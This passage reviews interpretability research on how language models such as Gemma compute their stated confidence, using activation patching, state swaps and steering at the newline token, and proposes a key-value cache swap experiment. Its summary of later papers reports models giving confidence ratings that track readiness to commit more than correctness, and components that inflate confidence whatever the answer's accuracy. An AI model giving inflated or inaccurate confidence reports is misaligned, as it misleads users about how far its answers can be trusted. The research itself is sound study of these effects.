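The second experiment replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, which lowered the ratings of 200 high-confidence answers to the lowest class. It then restored the original state at one position at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the token after it. Restoring the colon in late layers necessarily recovered nearly all of it, because the colon's final state determines the token the model generates next.

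Third, they replaced the newline's state with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25, so the model seems to need the newline's state to some extent. Replacing the colon's state in the same way had an effect only from about layer 30.

These three results could all occur if the newline only held a summary of the answer for the model to judge later. The fourth experiment therefore replaced the newline's state with one from a trial with a different question. A low-confidence donor lowered the rating of a high-confidence recipient, and the reverse swap raised it, with the largest effects at layer 26. Since any donor brings in material from a different question, Kumaran and colleagues also swapped states between trials with the same level of confidence. Swaps between different levels moved the ratings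 further than these did, and towards the donor's rating. Each group had 400 recipients, paired with donors whose questions and answers were of similar length.

The newline therefore holds information that differs between high-confidence and low-confidence trials and still affects the rating when copied into a trial with a different question. This information could be, for instance, a trace of how familiar the question's subject is, rather than a finished assessment. Questions that a model answers confidently may also concern better-known people and places, so copying that trace from the donor could shift a rating that the model works out only on request.

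Blocking the colon from attending to the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, so the model doesn't seem to judge the answer directly at the colon. Blocking every later token from attending to the newline changed 20% of ratings.

### Other models, and a check for abnormal states

The pattern held when Gemma rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and on multiple-choice exam questions and mathematics problems from school to competition level. It also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had less effect there. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, restoring and swapping the newline's state worked but averaging it did not. Probes found roughly as much information about confidence at the last token of the reasoning as at the newline, so the colon could probably get it from either. Magistral rated about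 92% of its answers "Almost certain", and swaps worked mainly from low to high confidence.

To check whether their changes had pushed Gemma into abnormal states, Kumaran and colleagues compared them with the natural variation between trials. In 95% of pairs of ordinary trials, the newline's states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Restoration, averaging and weak steering stayed within that range. Strong steering fell outside it, with similarities of 0.992 and 0.994, although the paper describes all the changes as within the natural range. The paper's table of these comparisons leaves out the swaps, which combine a natural state from one trial with a question from another, a combination that would not occur naturally.

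Cosine similarity is an insensitive measure here, since even unrelated questions score 0.998, and the noise that ruined recall in Deng and colleagues' test left a similarity of 0.995. The control position is better evidence, because equally large changes to the token after the newline had no effect on the ratings, so a general disturbance can't easily explain the results.

### What the newline holds besides token probabilities

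Gemma's stated confidence seems to reflect more than how probable the answer's tokens were when the model generated them. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including the mean, the minimum and the variance of their logarithms, which together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The newline's state at layer 40 explained another 38%. Changes at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities of the first answer token, had no effect on the ratings.

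The 38% comes from a probe at a layer well above those where changing the newline worked best. It shows that the newline contains more than token probabilities, but not that the model uses all of that information for the rating.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. Kumaran's later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), casts doubt on that interpretation. Models answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

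In four models that answered without written reasoning, he removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64 where 0.5 is chance, but scored 0.49 for correctness. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the state just after the answer scored 0.94 for the coming decision and about 0.66 for correctness. Steering that model along a direction for stated confidence also shifted its decisions. The extra information may therefore be closer to a readiness to stand by the answer than to an estimate of whether it is true.

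Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied the last position of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, they found a small set of components in the middle and late layers that raise stated confidence at that position, largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. Subtracting part of this effect reduced Qwen's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.492 to 0.111 on one set of questions. These results are compatible with cached retrieval, because a model could retrieve an assessment and then inflate it. The interventions changed only the last position, so they can't show where the assessment came from.

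### Swapping only the stored entries

Kumaran and colleagues make all their changes to the newline in its residual stream. Their experiments therefore show that the newline's cached entries matter as a group, but not which layers' entries matter, or whether the keys or the values are responsible. After a swap at layer 26, the newline also keeps attending to the recipient's answer in the remaining layers, so its new entries mix the donor's state with the recipient's text.

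In a direct test, the model would process a high-confidence prompt up to and including the newline. The experimenter would then overwrite the newline's keys and values, in a few layers at a time, with those from a low-confidence run, leaving all the entries for the question and answer unchanged. The model would then process the instructions and give its rating. The donor's newline would have to be at the same position, or its keys would need rotating, and same-confidence donors would again serve as a control.

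If the rating moved closer to the donor's than it did in the control, the newline's stored entries would be enough to shift stated confidence. The layers where the swap worked would show where the model stores the information. Earlier results suggest layers above 26, perhaps around 30 to 36, where blocking the colon from attending to the newline had the most effect in a shortened prompt. Swapping the keys and values separately could show whether the swap changes the content later tokens receive from the newline or only how much they attend to it.

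If swapping the cache entries at every layer didn't change the rating, the residual-stream result would need another explanation. The donor's state might have affected the rating only after the newline's later layers combined it with the recipient's answer. If same-confidence donors shifted the rating just as much, that would point to general disruption.

The swap could also be made at different points in the prompt. If it changed the rating when made before the instructions but not when made just before the final colon, the instruction tokens would have stored the information and passed it on, much as later tokens stored the decision about the order in Li's experiments.

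The donor prompt must differ from the recipient before the newline, because causal prefix invariance otherwise makes the newline's cache entries identical. But a donor with a different question brings in content from that question. The donor can instead keep the same question and answer and vary an earlier sentence of fixed length, for example one that supports the answer or casts doubt on it.

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) used that kind of design for a different self-report. Four models read a one-sentence document, answered a question and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document names Paris or describes snow on the hills, but it reports "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second. The documents had the same number of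 tokens, so the positions matched.

Afendulev and colleagues copied the keys and values of the question and answer from one run (the donor) to another (the recipient) after the model had answered but before it was asked about the answer's source. Every report of the source followed the donor in all four models, although the recipient's document and all the words stayed the same. Copying back a run's own entries, or copying those of a donor in the same condition, changed no reports. Replacing the document's entries after the answer also changed no reports, though the models could quote the new document. On longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the donor.

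Two details matter for a test on confidence. First, most of the information was outside the answer's entries. In three of the models, copying the answer's entries alone changed at most 3% of reports, while copying the question's entries, which included the template tokens before the answer, changed 75% to 100%. Second, changing a report sometimes took both keys and values. In the two smaller models, the donor's values alone always turned "knowledge" into "context", but made the reverse change in only 11% and 47% of cases. The donor's keys alone never made the reverse change, and both together always did. A test that swapped only the newline's values could therefore miss an effect that also needs the keys.

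Afendulev and colleagues can't tell whether the stored state records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. Similarly, a successful swap at the newline wouldn't show whether the swap had moved an assessment or something the model uses to make one.

### Other routes to the rating

Even a clear positive result at the newline would not rule out other routes. Restoring its state recovered only about a quarter of the lost confidence, though part of the shortfall may arise because the damaged answer still affected every other position. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the newline attend to it, 40% changed. The rest of the information presumably goes through the instruction tokens, which come after the newline. Some of them already mention confidence, so the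 model could still make part of the assessment in response to the request, before the colon.

The last token of the answer is another likely source. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B whether its own answers were correct and measured how well it separated right from wrong answers using d′, a score that is 0 when a model can't tell them apart. Damaging the answer's tokens lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Yet replacing the newline's state with an average had almost no effect at any layer. At layer 27, averaging the last answer token left d′ at 0.82, and averaging both tokens lowered it to 0.31.

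For error detection, the newline's state is largely sufficient but not necessary, because the last answer token carries much of the same information. If stated confidence works the same way, swapping only the newline's cache entries would understate how much the model relies on a stored assessment, so the test should also swap the last answer token's entries, both alone and together with the newline's.
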